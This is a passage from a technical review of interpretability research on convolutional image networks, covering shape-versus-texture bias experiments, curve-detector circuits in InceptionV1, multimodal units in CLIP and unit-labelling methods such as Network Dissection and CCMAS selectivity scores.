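Twenty people took part, and they chose from written category names, not icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
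| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP ViT (a transformer trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy with much of the texture removed, but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs of this kind depend mainly on local shape, and that the conflict experiment made this look like a texture bias.

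The table doesn't quite support that ranking, because the alterations aren't equally severe. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing leaves about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape. A stronger texture filter might have hurt the network's performance much more, but the stronger filters they tried also damaged shape.

Besides rearranging parts, the shuffle cuts through small patches of the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 6 × 6 grid makes tiles of about 37 pixels. Only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel patches fit inside one tile, so nearly every patch that a BagNet-33 scores would be cut. A network could therefore do badly on these images even if it ignored arrangement completely. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the edges of the tiles may affect the results, and that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways,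 which would make networks trained with them better prepared for the shuffle.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture full of bottles as a texture, though each bottle has a contour. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repeated patterns and fine surface detail, so they would call the contour local shape. Under either definition, the older ImageNet CNNs seem to rely heavily on small-scale structure and much less on the overall outline. The stronger part of the 2025 study is probably its comparison of the two ResNet-50s, which have the same architecture. After the finer shuffle, one keeps more than twice as much accuracy as the other.

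The features a network relies on also depend on its training data. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on medical images and on aerial and satellite photographs. The medical networks tended to rely more on colour, and the aerial and satellite networks more on texture.

### Why conflict and removal give different answers

Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline adds 4 points for "cat", the fur adds 6, and no other category gets more than 2. If elephant skin replaces the fur, "elephant" gets 6 points and "cat" gets 4, so the network answers "elephant". If it follows texture on every conflict image, its shape bias is 0%.

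If the fur is smoothed away and nothing replaces it, "cat" still has 4 points against 2, so the answer is right. The network follows texture whenever the cues disagree, but it doesn't need texture to recognise a cat. Burgert and colleagues use "preference" for which cue a network follows in such conflicts and "reliance" for whether it needs a cue. Photographs usually contain several cues to the same category, so there is no reason to expect the two measures to agree.

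The shape-bias score can also rise without any improvement in how a network handles shape. If further training cuts the fur's contribution from 6 to 3 and leaves the outline's at 4, the score rises from 0% to 100%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) raises this objection. Reduced use of texture might explain some of the ResNet-50's increase to 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet, but probably not all of it. That network got 79% on the repainted images, where the best BagNet got 49%, so it must have learned to use something larger than a 33-pixel patch.

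The "visual anagrams" in that study are meant to test overall shape directly. Each is a set of 16 square patches that can be arranged to show one object, such as a wolf, or rearranged to show another, such as an elephant. Both pictures contain the same patches, so a network has to use their arrangement to tell the wolf from the elephant.

Newer networks still do worse than people at recognizing outlines. Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026), a German radio report from September, describes how the neuroscientist Biyu He and her team compared more than 200 deep networks with human participants. All the networks did worse than people on plain silhouettes. When the team filled outlines of cats and butterflies with small crosses, people could still name the animals, but most of the networks gave answers such as crossword puzzle, window grid or chain mail. The cross-filled outlines repeat the conflict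 design with a different texture. The silhouette test has the same weakness as earlier ones, because networks rarely see such pictures in training.

### Represented or used

All of these experiments measure a network's answers, which may not reflect everything its layers represent. Work on the brain shows that behavior and representation can differ. People are very sensitive to how the parts of an object are arranged, but Jagadeesh and Gardner found in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* that activity in the brain areas that respond to particular categories doesn't distinguish natural images from scrambled ones with the same features. They found a similar insensitivity in CNNs trained on ImageNet.

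Texture might be why CNNs predict brain activity so well. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, attribute the predictions to texture information. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) makes the same argument and notes that networks that recognize objects better don't reliably predict neural responses better. But CNNs may represent texture differently from people. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, studied the channel correlations that style transfer treats as texture and report a mismatch with how people perceive textures.

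Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied what layers represent by controlling what the training images contained. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify images by one of these properties, then froze the weights and trained a decoder, a linear classifier, to predict each property from a layer's activations. A property counts as represented if the decoder does better than chance.

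Colour, shape and texture could all be decoded from the untrained network, colour most easily and texture least easily. Training on one property made it easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already at the ceiling. The other two became harder to decode than before training but stayed above chance, so the networks kept some information that was useless for their task.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two properties predicted the label equally well. If every triangle is red and every red object is a triangle, for example, a network can learn either property or both. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, as measured by how easily each could be decoded, and this order was the same before training. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, shape was harder to decode from some layers of AlexNet than it had been before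 training.

Shape beat texture here, but this need not contradict the texture bias. A network can apparently have plenty of shape information in its layers and still classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Although the artificial images differ from ImageNet, where nobody controls how well each property predicts the label, Hermann and Lampinen also cite an earlier study of an ImageNet-trained CNN in which shape was easier to decode than texture from the convolutional layers.

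A decoder can't show whether the network uses what it represents. Hermann and Lampinen measured use separately in only one experiment, which had no images. A small fully connected network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The first 16 contained an easy clue to the label, which a weighted sum could extract. The other 16 contained a hard clue that required combining inputs, such as whether exactly one of two inputs was 1. They measured how much the network used one clue by testing it on data in which the other clue did not predict the label.

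When the easy clue was right 80% of the time and the hard one 90%, the network mostly used the easy one. The decoder could read the easy clue fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but it could read the hard clue reliably only when the network was using it. If the same holds for image classifiers, being able to decode an easy property such as colour is weak evidence that the network uses it.

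Changing the image has the opposite limitation, because it can show that texture decides an answer but not which layer or units carry the texture. Finding those units requires labelled images, and testing whether the answer depends on them requires ablation. The network's answers also can't show whether a code is localist or distributed, since mixing a layer's axes, as in the stripes example, can turn one into the other without changing any score.

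## Case studies of individual units and their connections

A researcher who has a CNN can read its weights, and so can also test a single unit in many ways and follow the connections into and out of it. A group at OpenAI did this with InceptionV1 in a series of articles called Circuits. One of them, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), is entirely about ten units in the early layer mixed3b.

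They chose these units as a test case because most researchers accept that first-layer filters detect edges, but many doubt that deeper units detect anything a person could name. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges and are easy to draw, and mixed3b is close enough to the input for researchers to follow every connection back to the pixels.

### Ten units that respond to curves

Each of the ten units responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, at its own preferred orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, give seven arguments that the units really detect curves. Each counts against a different alternative:

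| Evidence | What it counts against |
| --- | --- |
| Images synthesised to excite the units always contain curves | The units respond to something that merely accompanies curves in photographs |
| Photographs at every level of activation fit the same description | The units respond to something else when they are only moderately active |
| Drawn curves excite the units, and lines and corners do so much less | The response depends on colour or texture, or on any shape at the right angle |
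| As a photograph rotates, one unit takes over from the next | The ten units detect ten different things |
| The weights from earlier layers spell out a way to detect curves | The units have a second major cause of firing that the test images missed |
| Units for circles and spirals take input from the curve units | The rest of the network ignores them |
| A hand-built copy behaves similarly | The researchers have misread the weights |

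Cammarata and colleagues did the most laborious work on a single unit, number 379, which is active in about 11% of cases. They sampled image patches across its whole range of activations, including the negative values that the ReLU later removes. The strongest activations came from clean curves at the preferred orientation, and weaker ones came from curves too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and patches without arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

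Unit 379 seems to detect curves rather than clocks, although many of the patches that excite it most show clocks. Before the ReLU, a unit's value is a weighted sum, so researchers can split it exactly into contributions from the layer below (each activation times its weight). For each patch, Cammarata and colleagues synthesised an image of the features that had contributed, and these images showed curves.

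Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. Activation separated the labels cleanly, but the unit also responded to some patches he had labelled unrelated. The contribution images showed faint curves in many of these patches, and the article suggests that the unit detects curves better than a person does. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the layer below already contains simpler curve detectors with strong weights to unit 379, and an image built from their contributions would probably look curved even if the unit had responded to noise.

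Strong activations are so rare that they barely show up in a plot of how often each value occurs. Cammarata and colleagues therefore multiplied each activation value by its frequency. If a unit outputs 100 for one image in a hundred and 5 for twenty in a hundred, both groups add 1 to its average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, but 45% is a lot to explain that way. They also give no figure for the share of curves that the unit misses, because labelling errors among the many weak activations would overwhelm the estimate.

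Drawings gave cleaner results because the researchers could set each curve's radius and orientation. Some simple drawn curves raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing a curve's colour or filling it in made little difference, and the unit responded to a wide range of radii.

A straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius, and the unit responds somewhat to edges in a narrow band of orientations, so it might respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the researchers drew angles. The unit responded when either arm of the angle lined up with part of its preferred curve, more strongly when both did, and more strongly still as the researchers rounded the corner. The drawings also showed a weakness, since some barely visible changes in orientation or radius changed the activation by several standard deviations.

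When the researchers rotated photographs of curves, each unit's response rose and fell in a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and the next unit became active as the previous one stopped responding. A curve at an in-between orientation should therefore activate two neighbouring units. A single unit represents a curve's rough orientation, but the exact angle is encoded in the relative activity of neighbouring units.

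The ten units leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations they cover. "Double curve" units, which each respond to two different orientations, help fill these gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find directions that respond to curves at missing orientations.

The units also respond a little more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the spokes of a wheel. Networks trained on Places show the same preference, and nobody knows why. Wheels and clock rims may be common in photographs, or the preference may be a side effect of how the network builds the units. "Curve detector" is a good label for these units, but it doesn't cover this preference.

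### How edges become curves

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out how earlier layers produce the curve units. Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter quotes their outline of the process, which has four stages:

1. Units in the first layers detect edges with Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns at a particular angle.
2. Later units combine these edges into rough "proto-lines".
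3. Proto-lines feed two kinds of unit: line detectors and early curve detectors.
4. The curve units in mixed3b combine the lines and early curves.

In each case, an earlier unit has positive weights at the positions where its preferred line or curve would be tangent to the larger shape.

Between the last two stages, the connection from one unit to another is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. For an early curve unit and a mixed3b curve unit with similar orientations, the positive weights form an arc, with zero or slightly negative weights around it. If the early unit prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. These grids slightly simplify the network by merging two of its steps and ignoring the ReLU between them.

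In an invented example, a unit for dome-shaped arcs takes input only from line detectors. Its weights are +1 each for a rising line on the left, a horizontal line at the top and a falling line on the right, and −0.5 each for horizontal lines on either side of the top. A dome activates the three matching detectors, for a total of 3. A roof-shaped angle activates only the rising and falling ones, for a total of 2. A long horizontal line activates the detector at the top and the two beside it, which gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The real unit responded to drawings of angles and curves in roughly this pattern.

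The negative weights may also explain why the mixed3b units don't respond to curves that face the opposite way, while early curve units respond to them weakly.

Since the ten curve units are approximately rotated copies of one another, anyone who understands the weights of one mostly understands the others. Many of the units that feed into them are also rotated copies of one another. Shah estimates that this repetition reduces how much there is to understand by a factor of about 50.

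To test their account, the researchers built a curve-detecting network. One of them set its roughly 50,000 weights by hand, without looking at InceptionV1's. The hand-built network's units respond to drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations much as InceptionV1's do.

The rule in the weights is therefore enough to detect drawn curves, but the hand-built units, unlike the trained ones, are not robust to the colour and texture that photographs contain. *Zoom In* also mentions many smaller weights into the trained curve units whose role its authors don't understand.

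### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues make three general claims about neural networks and call the claims speculative. They compare them to three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

Olah and colleagues' first claim is that features are the basic units of a neural network and correspond to directions. They define a feature as a number the network computes from its input, and a meaningful feature as one that responds to a property people can put into words. They often, but not always, find single units the most helpful directions to study.

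Their evidence is a set of examples. Besides the curve units, they describe "high-low frequency detectors", which respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and smooth areas on the other. These seem to help locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected to find such units, so the finding probably does not just reflect their expectations. They also describe a unit in a deeper layer that responds to dog heads at any angle.

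The second claim is that weights connect features into "circuits" that people can also understand. The curve units and their inputs are one circuit. Another spans four layers and detects dog heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each pathway inhibits the other. Units in the last of these layers take input from both pathways, so they respond to a head facing either way. Some units for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. The same team found that, without the right-facing head-and-neck unit, the network misclassifies animals that face right.

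In this circuit, InceptionV1 represents how the parts of a dog are arranged, which bears on the dispute about shape and texture. A network could instead detect dogs from a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts, as a BagNet does, and Olah and colleagues had half expected something like that. But InceptionV1 also has more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways, and one circuit can't show how much the network's outputs depend on arrangement in general.

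The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues describe their evidence for it as anecdotal. They found curve and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well as InceptionV1, and saw a few low-level features recur in networks trained on Places. They warn that units in two networks can be strongly correlated without detecting the same thing. For example, a unit for fur texture and a unit for dog bodies would often be active on the same photographs. To establish the claim for circuits, researchers would have to show that the same weights form between the same features in several networks, and *Zoom In* doesn't show this.

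### A clean car unit and a mixed one

One unit in mixed4c, a layer in the middle of InceptionV1, responds to cars. It takes input from units for windows, car bodies and wheels in the previous layer. Windows help activate it when they are near the top of its field of view, and wheels when they are near the bottom.

In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs, instead of keeping a separate car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. A later layer can still tell whether the picture showed a car or a dog, as long as the two rarely appear together.

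In the car circuit, InceptionV1 separates cars from dogs in layer mixed4c and then mixes them in a later layer. The mixed units in this circuit therefore can't be explained by a failure to separate the things they respond to.

In mixed4e, a still deeper layer, unit 55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The synthesised images include complete cat heads with whiskers as well as shiny metal car fronts, which suggests that the unit isn't detecting the slight resemblance between cat eyes and headlights. By the standard of these studies, it responds to two unrelated things.

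Mixed units like this make circuits much harder to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. "Zoom In" describes mixed units as a major obstacle to understanding networks through circuits. It suggests that it may be possible to convert a network into an equivalent one with pure features, or to train networks that never mix them.

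### Units for people and places in CLIP

In 2005, neuroscientists reported that a cell in a patient's brain responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports units with similar responses in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. The units are in the last convolutional layer of versions of CLIP that process images with a modified ResNet. Other versions use a transformer.

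One unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man and spiders, to comic-book drawings and spider icons, and to the printed word "spider". By comparison, a person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or text.

For each unit, Goh and colleagues looked at synthesised images and the photographs that activated it most. They also made images of written English words and recorded which words activated it most. To show a unit's facets separately, they steered the synthesis towards a theme, such as faces or text. They trained a linear classifier to recognise the theme from a lower layer's activations and used its weights in the synthesis objective.

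"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines a few units much more closely than the rest. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, the researchers took about 650 images from across its range of activations and sorted them by hand without seeing the activations. Among images that activated the unit by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. The researchers also collected photographs of public figures giving speeches. Those of Mike Pence, Trump's vice-president, activated the unit too, though less than those of Trump did.

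Because of those weaker responses, Goh and colleagues don't call these units grandmother cells. A unit for Barack Obama also responds to Michelle Obama, and a unit for morning responds to pictures of breakfast. They compare the units to topics, with the named person as the strongest example of a wider subject. They also avoid the term "concept neurons", which neuroscientists have used for similar brain cells, because it might encourage people to read too much into the units.

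Whether they are right depends on the definition of a grandmother cell. Bowers's definition allows weaker responses to similar things, and the Trump unit comes fairly close to meeting it. The unit would probably fail the stricter test of Gale and colleagues, which allows no overlap in activation between the category and everything else.

CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of units rather than a unit for each person. The Trump unit, for instance, helps to represent Pence. CLIP also combines units to represent emotions, so "I feel bored" corresponds mainly to a unit for relaxation and one for grumpiness. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, CLIP can often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit and no obvious combination such as "California" plus "city". CLIP therefore seems to use both localist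 and distributed codes in the same layer.

Goh and colleagues used some of the units to predict CLIP's answers. One unit responds both to waste containers and to words such as "trash". When they printed "trash" in eight places on ImageNet photographs, a classifier using CLIP's activations changed its answer to "waste container" for 95% of them. Printing "meow" changed the answer to "Siamese cat" for 46%. The printed words must have changed many other activations as well, so these results don't show that a single unit was responsible.

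### Channels that follow a goal

The same approach works for a CNN that doesn't classify images. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that takes in a picture of a maze and chooses the moves of a mouse looking for cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

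"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" examines a convolutional network trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. It reports that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network track the cheese. The location of the activity in each channel shows where the cheese is. Changing a single activation in one of these channels often sent the mouse somewhere else, though this gave only partial control over where it went.

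The researchers describe the representation of the goal as redundant and distributed. More than one channel represents the goal, and an observer can read several of them individually. This is closer to having several copies of a localist code than to a pattern that makes sense only as a whole. The researchers changed the activations and watched what the mouse did, so they have direct evidence that the network uses these channels.

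### Hand-picked units

Hu and colleagues argue that, besides showing that a unit matters, researchers should say what operation it performs and derive predictions that would distinguish this account from others. Few studies of single units do this. *Curve Circuits* does it in unusual detail, since a network built from its account behaves as the account predicts, at least on drawn curves.

But mixed3b has 480 channels, and Cammarata and colleagues chose these ten partly because they were easy to study. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They argue that the basics of most groups of units are nonetheless clear at a glance from the synthesised images and photographs that excite them. Geirhos and colleagues' experiments on synthetic images are one reason to distrust such quick judgements.

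One unit in CLIP responds most strongly to flags, country names and other symbols of East Africa. At medium activations, which are far more common, it responds mostly to the ethnicity of the people in the picture. A researcher who looked only at the images that activate it most strongly would miss most of what it responds to.

Even after close study, it can be unclear how to label a unit. The photographs that activate one unit in mixed4a, the layer after the curve units, show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions rather than of upward-facing curves, as it first appears to be, but they say that this is a judgement call.

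*Zoom In* says that the typical unit, or in some cases another direction, is understandable. It bases this on thousands of hours of looking at units, but doesn't count how many were understandable. Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer of one CLIP model and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. The 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure is 64% to 88%, which accounts for the small sample but not for the possibility that other people would have judged the same units differently. The result also can't be assumed to hold for InceptionV1, which learned from category labels rather than captions.

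## Scoring units against labelled images

Judging units by eye is slow, and two people may judge the same unit differently. To cover whole layers, researchers instead run labelled images through the network and calculate how well each unit's activations match the labels. The calculation is repeatable, but the score depends heavily on the formula. One unit in AlexNet scores 0.97 out of 1 for monarch butterflies on one measure of selectivity and 0.08 on another.

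### The 60 strongest images

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on ImageNet and one on 205 kinds of scene from Places. They suspected that a network needs objects to recognise scenes. To test this, they removed labelled objects from photographs one at a time, always the one that mattered least to the network's score, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed still remained at the end in 87% of the bedroom photographs.

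They then took the 60 images that activated each unit most and highlighted the region responsible. To find the size of this region, they moved a small covering patch over about 5,000 positions in each image and recorded how much the activation changed. After the last pooling step, a unit's receptive field is 195 pixels across, but in the Places network only a region about 72 pixels across had much effect.

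Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, named a theme that the 60 images shared and marked the images that didn't fit. They also sorted the theme into one of six kinds, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. The unit's score is

precision = images that fit the theme / 60

If 50 of the 60 images show lamps, the precision is 0.83. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above Zhou and colleagues' cut-off of 0.75. The theme could be anything a worker noticed, such as blue, wood or legs, so a unit with high precision is an object detector only if its theme is an object.

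They counted 141 of the 256 units in the Places network's last convolutional layer as object detectors, though the training labels named only scenes. Fifteen units detected buildings, nine detected people, and six each detected a particular type of lamp. The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs. In the Places network, the number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object is for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it is (0.54).

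### Five scores for one unit

Precision depends only on the top 60 images, while other scores use more of the data. Suppose five butterfly images give a unit activations of 10, 9, 6, 5 and 0. Of 20 other images, one gives 8, three give 4 and 16 give 0. In the table, A is the butterfly category and μ is a mean activation. Recall is the share of A's images above a threshold, and specificity is the share of other images below it.

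| Score | Formula | This unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision over the top n images | images of A among the top n / n | 2/2 = 1 (for n = 2) |
| Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) | (μ of A − μ of the rest) / (μ of A + μ of the rest) | (6 − 1)/(6 + 1) = 0.71 |
| Strict localist selectivity | lowest activation in A > highest activation outside A | no, because 0 < 8 |
| Recall at perfect precision | images of A above every other image / images of A | 2/5 = 0.40 |
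| Maximum informedness | highest value of recall + specificity − 1 at any threshold | 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75 |

A unit that passes the strict localist test has a recall at perfect precision of 1, so the fourth score shows how far a unit falls short of that test. Informedness is highest with a threshold between 4 and 5. The unit's activation exceeds that threshold for four of the five butterflies and one other image.

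In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues introduced the CCMAS formula, adapted from measures in neuroscience. They averaged each channel's activation over all positions, then compared its highest category mean with its mean across all the other categories. A score of 0 means the unit's average activation is the same for every category, and 1 means only one category activates it. They note that a unit with a little information about every category would score low.

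Gale and colleagues constructed examples in which CCMAS overstates or understates a unit's selectivity. A unit that responds to a single butterfly image and nothing else gets the maximum score of 1. A unit whose activation is 0.9 for every butterfly image and 0.8 for every other image scores only 0.06, although all the butterfly images rank above the rest.

### Network Dissection

These five scores treat each image as a whole. The label "street" on a photograph can't show whether a unit responds to the cars, the windows or the sky. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) solved this by comparing activations with labels for individual pixels.

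They merged five existing datasets into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts. These are scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the full image. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
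3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels labelled for each concept, and give the unit the label that matches best.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

M is the set of pixels the unit marks in an image, L is the set labelled with the concept, and the sums run over the images with labels of that kind. A unit with an IoU above 0.04 counts as a detector.

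That cut-off is low. Suppose a concept covers 1% of all pixels and the unit marks 0.5%. If 0.06% of the pixels belong to both, the IoU is 0.06 / (1 + 0.5 − 0.06) = 0.042. The unit passes, although 88% of the pixels it marks show something else. The overlap is still 12 times what chance would produce, so the label is informative, but calling the unit a "detector" overstates its selectivity. For very common concepts, the cut-off can be too strict. If walls covered 20% of all pixels, a unit that marked 0.5% of pixels, all of them wall, would score only 0.5/20 = 0.025 and fail.

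Bau and colleagues say that using a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not how the networks rank. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for estimating how many units in a layer really detect something.

The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), includes a check with human raters. They looked at 15 image patches for each unit of the Places-trained AlexNet and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from people and some from the procedure:

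| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units that people could describe | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| … as a colour or texture | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
| … as a material or part | 0 | 2 | 15 | 26 | 24 |
| … as an object or scene | 2 | 26 | 124 | 141 | 135 |
| Votes in favour of people's phrases | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
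| Votes in favour of the procedure's labels | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The automatic labels are worst in the early layers, where Broden often has no term for what a unit detects. A unit that responds to an unlisted pattern gets a poor score or a wrong name. For example, the procedure gave the name "crosswalk" to a conv4 unit that people had described as "horizontal lines".

### Which networks have the most detectors

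For each network, the researchers counted the different concepts that matched at least one unit in the last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by DenseNet-161 (a network that passes each layer's output to many later ones), VGG-16, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. The researchers suggest that depth helps, but the layers also differ in size. VGG-16 had the most concepts relative to the number of units in the layer.

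A layer's width affects how many concepts its units detect. Tripling AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units and removing the network's hidden fully connected layers produced detectors for many more concepts, although accuracy barely changed. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

Networks trained on Places had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. Networks trained without human labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white images had almost no colour detectors, as expected if units represent what the task requires.

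Units can also change what they detect. After an ImageNet network was trained further on Places, 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their label. One of the others changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, perhaps because it still responded to white, textured areas.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. They replaced the hand-labelled pixels with the output of a segmentation network, which labels the pixels of any image, and raised the share of marked positions to 1%. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched fewer objects (28) and slightly more parts (25).

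Their best-documented example is unit 150, which matches airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. The training labels included airfields, hangars and runways but not airplanes. On ImageNet photographs, which were not in the network's training data, a simple threshold on this unit separated airliners and warplanes from everything else with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so 85.6% corresponds to an informedness of 0.71.

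Luck can't explain most of the matches between units and concepts, although with more than a thousand concepts to choose from, any unit's best match might look good by luck. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of AlexNet's conv5 layer, they found 80% fewer matching concepts.

### Gale and colleagues' survey of AlexNet

Gale and colleagues applied the whole-image scores to the same units of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet. They used only the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly, and analysed 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7.

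Gale and colleagues found no localist units. The highest recall at perfect precision was only 0.08, for unit 255 in fc7, so at least one image of something else activated that unit more strongly than 92% of the monarch butterfly images did. This measure is strict, because one odd photograph among 720,000 can greatly lower the score. But they saw much the same pattern when they allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to come from other categories.

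CCMAS gave a very different impression. In fc7, 1,487 units scored above 0.9, about two-thirds of those tested, while only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The next table lists the top hidden unit in each layer by each score, with precision over the top 100 images:

| Unit | CCMAS | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest CCMAS in conv5 (unit 78) | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Highest CCMAS in fc6 (unit 582) | 0.93 | 0.01 |
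| Highest CCMAS in fc7 (unit 31) | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Highest precision in conv5 (unit 0) | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Highest precision in fc6 (unit 1199) | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Highest precision in fc7 (unit 255) | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The high CCMAS scores come largely from images that don't activate a unit at all. When most activations are zero, the average across all other categories is tiny, so any category that occasionally activates the unit gets a high score. Several categories can therefore score high for the same unit. One fc7 unit scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common category among the images that activate it most strongly is orangutans. A unit could hardly score so high for two unrelated categories if CCMAS measured selectivity for one.

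Gale and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise synthesised images. They used a generator to make 100 images for each of 3,299 units and showed each set to five or six people, who said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common.

| | conv5 | fc6 | output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
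| Of those, name matches the category of the most activating photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Of those, name matches the category with the highest CCMAS | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

The 4.3% for conv5 is only 11 units. For one of them, people said "dogs" and the most activating photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class identified by CCMAS was "monitor".

The test is demanding. In the output column, about 40% of units didn't reach the 80% mark, even though each stands for an ImageNet category by design. Hidden units do far worse, partly because the instructions told people to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

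### The monarch butterfly unit

Unit 1199 in fc6 looks like a monarch butterfly detector by the older measures. Its precision is 0.98, because 59 of the 60 images that activate it most show monarchs, and its CCMAS is 0.92. Gale and colleagues argue that both scores are misleading.

They point out that the dataset has 1,241 monarchs and only 59 of them, about 5%, are among the 60 images that activate the unit most. But even a perfect monarch unit would have only 60 there, so the 5% shows how little of the category precision tests, not that the unit misses the rest. The full set of activations is better evidence that the unit misses monarchs. Monarchs appear at every level from 0 to the maximum of 95, with an average of 39, and 72 of them don't activate the unit at all.

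Gale and colleagues' other argument concerns false alarms. At the threshold with the highest informedness, 0.82, they report that more than 99% of the images above it are not monarchs. This sounds damning, but monarchs make up only about 1 in 580 of the images. Suppose the threshold catches 90% of the monarchs and excludes 92% of everything else, which gives the same informedness:

- monarchs above the threshold: 0.90 × 1,241 ≈ 1,117
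- other images above the threshold: 0.08 × 720,295 ≈ 57,600
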